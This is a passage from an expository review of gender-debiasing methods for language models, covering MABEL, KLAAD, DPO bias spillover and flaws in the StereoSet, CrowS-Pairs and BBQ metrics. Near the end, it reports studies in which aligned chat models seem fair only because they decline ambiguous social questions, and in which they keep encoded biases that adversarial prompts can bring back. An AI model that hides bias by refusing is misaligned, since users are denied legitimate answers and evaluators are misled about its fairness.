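BERT's StereoSet score for gender fell from 60.3 to 56.9, and its CrowS-Pairs score for gender fell from 57.3 to 50.8. Its language modelling score and GLUE average rose slightly, but its average SEAT score also rose, from 0.354 to 0.499. A developer who relied on SEAT would have rejected the method. He et al. had already decided not to use SEAT as a main measure because earlier work had found it unreliable.

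Part of MABEL's improvement over BERT came from contrastive training without gender swapping. On the kind of occupation sentence pairs that Kaneko and Bollegala used, BERT correctly answered "neutral" in 87.9 per cent of cases, a model with contrastive training but no gender swapping in 95.1 per cent, and MABEL in 98.3 per cent. The model without gender swapping thus achieved about 70 per cent of MABEL's gain in accuracy. It achieved only about a quarter of the gain in the average probability of the right answer, which was 0.80 for BERT, 0.83 for the model without gender swapping, and 0.92 for MABEL.

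### Evening out how well gendered words fit their contexts

Neural collapse is a pattern that can appear late in the training of a classifier. The internal vectors for each class gather around their average, and that average lines up with the vector the classifier uses to recognise the class. In a language model, every word is a class. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Collapsed Language Models Promote Fairness*, noticed that this alignment was more even across gendered words in three debiased versions of BERT than in BERT itself. They turned the unevenness into a regulariser:

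R = standard deviation of cos(w, μ − m) over the gendered words

For each word, w is its output vector and μ is the average final-layer vector at positions where that word is the correct prediction. The vector m is the average of all the μ vectors. If the cosine is 0.5 for "he" and 0.3 for "she", R is 0.1. R is zero if both cosines are 0.4 or both are 0.1.

R doesn't involve occupations or traits, so it can't overfit to a list of stereotyped words, but it also doesn't directly push "nurse" away from "she". Any such effect must be indirect, and the evidence for it is mostly empirical. The table gives coreference F1 scores on WinoBias from Xu and colleagues, who added R to MABEL's training.

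| Model | Answer depends on meaning, pronoun fits stereotype | Answer depends on meaning, pronoun contradicts it | Gap when grammar gives the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 86.6 | 54.0 | 12.5 |
| MABEL | 84.9 | 61.2 | 3.4 |
| MABEL with R | 81.1 | 64.2 | 2.0 |

MABEL narrowed the gap between the first two columns from about 33 to 24 points, and R narrowed it further to 17. More than half of the second reduction came from worse results on sentences that fit the stereotype. Some loss is expected there, because a model that stops using a stereotype as a clue will miss answers it used to get right that way. The scores for MABEL alone are identical to those in the original paper, so differences in training setup may also have contributed.

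R made little difference on the biographies. The typical recall gap across occupations fell from 0.132 to 0.126 for MABEL and rose from 0.124 to 0.128 for another debiased model.

### Aligning attention between opposite sentences

Kim, Lee and Lee (2025), in *KLAAD*, worked with models that generate text. They took StereoSet items, such as one calling a man "dominant" and its opposite calling him "sensitive", and trained the model to distribute its attention similarly over both sentences. The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another:

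KL = sum of a × ln(a / s)

Here a is the share of attention a token gets in the anti-stereotyped sentence, and s is its share in the stereotyped one. If two tokens get 0.5 each in the anti-stereotyped sentence and 0.7 and 0.3 in the stereotyped one, the divergence is 0.087. Two other terms preserve word prediction and keep the vectors of sensible sentences apart from those of nonsensical ones.

The main test was BBQ, a set of 58,492 multiple-choice questions about nine attributes, including gender, age and disability. In one item, parents choose between a male and a female preschool teacher, and the model must answer who is a bad teacher. With no further information (an ambiguous context), the right answer is "unknown". A disambiguated context adds evidence, such as bad reviews of one teacher, and the right answer is then that teacher.

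| Model | Accuracy, ambiguous | Accuracy, disambiguated |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 (3 billion weights) | 4.0 → 7.2 | 48.8 → 53.2 |
| GPT-Neo (2.7 billion) | 18.5 → 22.3 | 50.0 → 45.3 |
| Gemma 2 (2 billion) | 5.1 → 52.6 | 45.2 → 30.7 |

Gemma's result, apparently the greatest success, doesn't require any understanding of the questions. A model that always picks a person at random would score 0 when the context doesn't give the answer and 50 when it does, close to Gemma's scores before training. One that answers "unknown" half the time and otherwise guesses would score 50 and 25, close to Gemma's scores afterwards. The training may mainly have made Gemma say "unknown" more often, whether or not the context gave the answer.

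Kim and colleagues also found a case where the CrowS-Pairs score improved while the model's preferences became stronger. Training Llama on synthetic counter-stereotypes lowered its score from 65.5 to 55.6, closer to the ideal of 50, but the average gap in log-probability between the paired sentences grew from 4.0 to 6.6. Their own method left the score almost unchanged, at 64.5, and narrowed the gap slightly, to 3.8.

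### Choosing a target: equality or real-world rates

All these methods assume that the two genders should be treated alike. Shrestha and Srinivasan (2025), in *LLM Bias Detection and Mitigation through the Lens of Desired Distributions*, let the developer choose the target. For each occupation, they convert the model's scores for male and female words into two shares that add up to 1, then penalise the distance from the chosen shares:

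bias = ½ × sum over both genders of target share × ln( target share / model's share )

About 92 per cent of American dental assistants are women. Suppose a model's shares are 70 per cent female and 30 per cent male. Its bias is 0.073 measured against the employment figures, because its female share is too low, and 0.044 measured against an equal split, because its female share is too high. Training would therefore raise the female share if the target were the employment figures and lower it if the target were an equal split.

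Shrestha and Srinivasan tested the method on occupations and templates not used in training, and averaged the results over five runs. The last column shows the rise in word-prediction loss for BERT and in perplexity for Llama, both measured on Wikipedia text.

| Model | Target | Bias before | Bias after | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | Equal shares | 0.096 | 0.0004 | 2.4% |
| BERT | Employment figures | 0.136 | 0.045 | 7.1% |
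| Llama 3.1 (8 billion weights) | Equal shares | 0.0008 | Not trained | – |
| Llama 3.1 (8 billion weights) | Employment figures | 0.118 | 0.051 | 1.3% |

AttenD, an older method that equalises attention, also brought BERT's bias, measured against equal shares, to almost zero. However, it raised the word-prediction loss from 0.44 to 10.8, slightly worse than random guessing, even though it preserves performance on GLUE.

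Llama's low score against equal shares also needs caution. For Llama, Shrestha and Srinivasan calculate the shares from the loss of the whole sentence. If this loss is an average over tokens, as it is by default in most software, it understates the difference between the female and male versions. For example, if the two versions of a six-token sentence differ in one word, and the female word is four times as likely as the male one, the average losses differ by only 0.23 and the female share comes out as 56 per cent instead of 80. Matching employment figures on this scale could also overcorrect the model, because a female share of 92 per cent would require the six-token sentence about a woman to be about two million times as likely as the one about a man.

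The right target depends on the use. If someone asks what proportion of dental assistants are women, the employment figure is the correct answer. If a model writes stories, the same target can lead it to exaggerate the real proportion, because a program that always picks the most likely word would make every dental assistant a woman. When a system assesses a particular applicant, a target proportion does not help. The employment rate does not measure that person's ability, and the system should give the same assessment if the gender changes. Real-world rates also vary between countries and over time, and some of them reflect past discrimination.

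### Preference training and bias that moves elsewhere

Developers of chat models often use direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on pairs of a chosen and a rejected answer:

loss = −ln σ( β × [ ln( P(chosen) / P₀(chosen) ) − ln( P(rejected) / P₀(rejected) ) ] )

P₀ is the probability before training, β is a constant and σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1. With β = 0.1, doubling the probability of the chosen answer and halving that of the rejected one lowers the loss from 0.69 to 0.63.

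The loss keeps falling as the gap between the answers widens, so equal treatment does not minimize it. A penalty of λd without an absolute value has the same problem. In *Mitigating Biases in Language Models via Bias Unlearning*, DPO on anti-stereotyped sentences steadily lowered the stereotype score of an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, and the bias would reverse unless the developer chose the settings precisely.

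Paraschou, Clemmensen and Das (2026), in *Intra-Fairness Dynamics*, used DPO on BBQ's gender questions, always with the correct answer as the chosen one. They then tested three chat models on separate gender questions and on the other attributes.

| Model | Average change in accuracy, all questions | Ambiguous | Disambiguated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | +14.5% | +2.8% | +26.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | +7.6% | +3.7% | +11.4% |
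| Qwen 2.5 7B | +3.7% | +2.9% | +5.5% |

With both kinds of question combined, accuracy improved for every attribute. But in ambiguous contexts, accuracy on questions about physical appearance fell in all three models (p < 0.001). Llama also got worse on sexual orientation and disability. Gains in disambiguated contexts outweighed these losses in the combined results. Mistral's gain is also partly due to formatting, since for most attributes it gave a valid answer letter 5 to 11 percentage points more often after training.

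Paraschou and colleagues call this bias spillover. The fall in accuracy shows that the models answered "unknown" less often when that was the right answer, but not whether they named the stereotyped person more often than the other one. The training may have made them more likely to name someone, since half the gender questions had a person as the right answer. *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?* also found side effects on untargeted groups, and the largest, both good and bad, concerned religion.

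BBQ's own bias score has a related weakness. According to *Beyond Bias Scores* (2026), the score for ambiguous questions is a product:

score = share of questions where the model names a person × (2 × share of those naming the stereotyped person − 1)

Suppose a model names a person in 40 per cent of questions and picks the stereotyped person in 60 per cent of those answers. Its score is 0.08. After debiasing, it names a person in 10 per cent of questions and picks the stereotyped person in 80 per cent of those answers. The score falls to 0.06, even though the preference for the stereotype is stronger. Developers should therefore report both shares.

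### Stereotypes that remain in chat models

Chat models can look fair on direct questions because they have learned to decline them. *CogBias* (2026) suggests that alignment training may lead models to refuse ambiguous social questions instead of giving unbiased answers, though its evidence is correlational. *BanglaBBQ* (2026) tested models including GPT-4.1-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3 on questions adapted to Bangladesh. All were at least 96 per cent accurate when the context gave the answer, but leaned towards the stereotype when the context was ambiguous.

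Gemini 2.5 Flash correctly answered "unknown" to 69 per cent of the ambiguous questions in Bangla, and its bias score was 0.218. If that score follows the standard formula, Gemini picked the stereotyped person in about 85 per cent of the cases where it named anyone. Training it to answer "unknown" more often would lower the score without necessarily changing that percentage.

Paraschou and colleagues cite two 2025 studies with similar findings. Bai, Wang and colleagues found that models trained to be explicitly unbiased still form implicit biased associations. Sun, Mao and colleagues compared versions of Llama 3 with 70 billion weights and found that, in ambiguous contexts, the aligned version often failed to represent race in its early layers, which probably kept its safeguards from activating. In such cases, removing group information from a model's internal vectors could make its behaviour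 worse.

*Alignment Reduces Expressed but Not Encoded Gender Bias*, from March 2026, measured both internal gender information and generated text on the same neutral prompts, and found that the two were consistently related. Fine-tuning reduced the bias in the text, but gender associations remained inside the model, and adversarial prompts could reactivate them. Static penalties have nearly the opposite problem, since they can remove bias from the vectors but leave the predictions biased.

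The remaining associations can appear in open-ended writing. Giskard, a company that tests AI systems, found that every model it evaluated produced harmful stereotypes in free text, including associations that the same model classified as harmful when asked. The models named in these studies are older than the leading chat models of late 2026, so the exact figures may no longer apply. Anyone training a current model still needs to test it in more than one format, as well as checking it on new words, on the intended task and over repeated runs.

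### When to penalise vectors

A vector penalty still makes sense when the vectors are the product. An embedding model for search converts a query and each document into vectors and ranks the documents by cosine. It doesn't predict words when it searches, so there are no probabilities to equalise, and the cosine itself determines who appears at the top. For a tool that searches CVs, the developer can penalise the difference that gender makes:

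penalty = λ × ( cos(query, CV) − cos(query, gender-swapped CV) )²

This is similar to MABEL's alignment loss. If the male and female versions of a CV have cosines of 0.62 and 0.58, the practical effect depends on how many other CVs score between them. With 200 in that range, swapping the gender moves the candidate 200 places. The change in rank is therefore a better final measure than the change in cosine.

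The closest evidence comes from an experiment by He and colleagues. They froze each model and trained only a new classification layer on the biographies, so training did not change the model's vectors.

| Method | Accuracy | Typical recall gap across occupations |
|---|---|---|
| None | 79.6% | 0.200 |
| Hidden-layer penalty of Kaneko and Bollegala | 78.3% | 0.214 |
| Repeated projections | 72.4% | 0.069 |
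| MABEL | 81.0% | 0.159 |

MABEL narrowed the gap by about a fifth, compared with 8 per cent when the whole model was fine-tuned. Debiasing the vectors may therefore help more when they are not retrained afterwards. Even without retraining, the hidden-layer penalty did not help, and the repeated projections lowered accuracy by seven points.

The same reasoning applies to a small system that uses a fixed table of static vectors for a task close to the measured association, such as linking pronouns to job titles. In Katô and Miyao's experiments, WEAT with matching word lists predicted the unfairness of such systems well. In a search tool, the penalty should cover only queries for which gender is irrelevant, because the model still has to distinguish gender when someone searches for a women's football team or a prostate cancer clinic.
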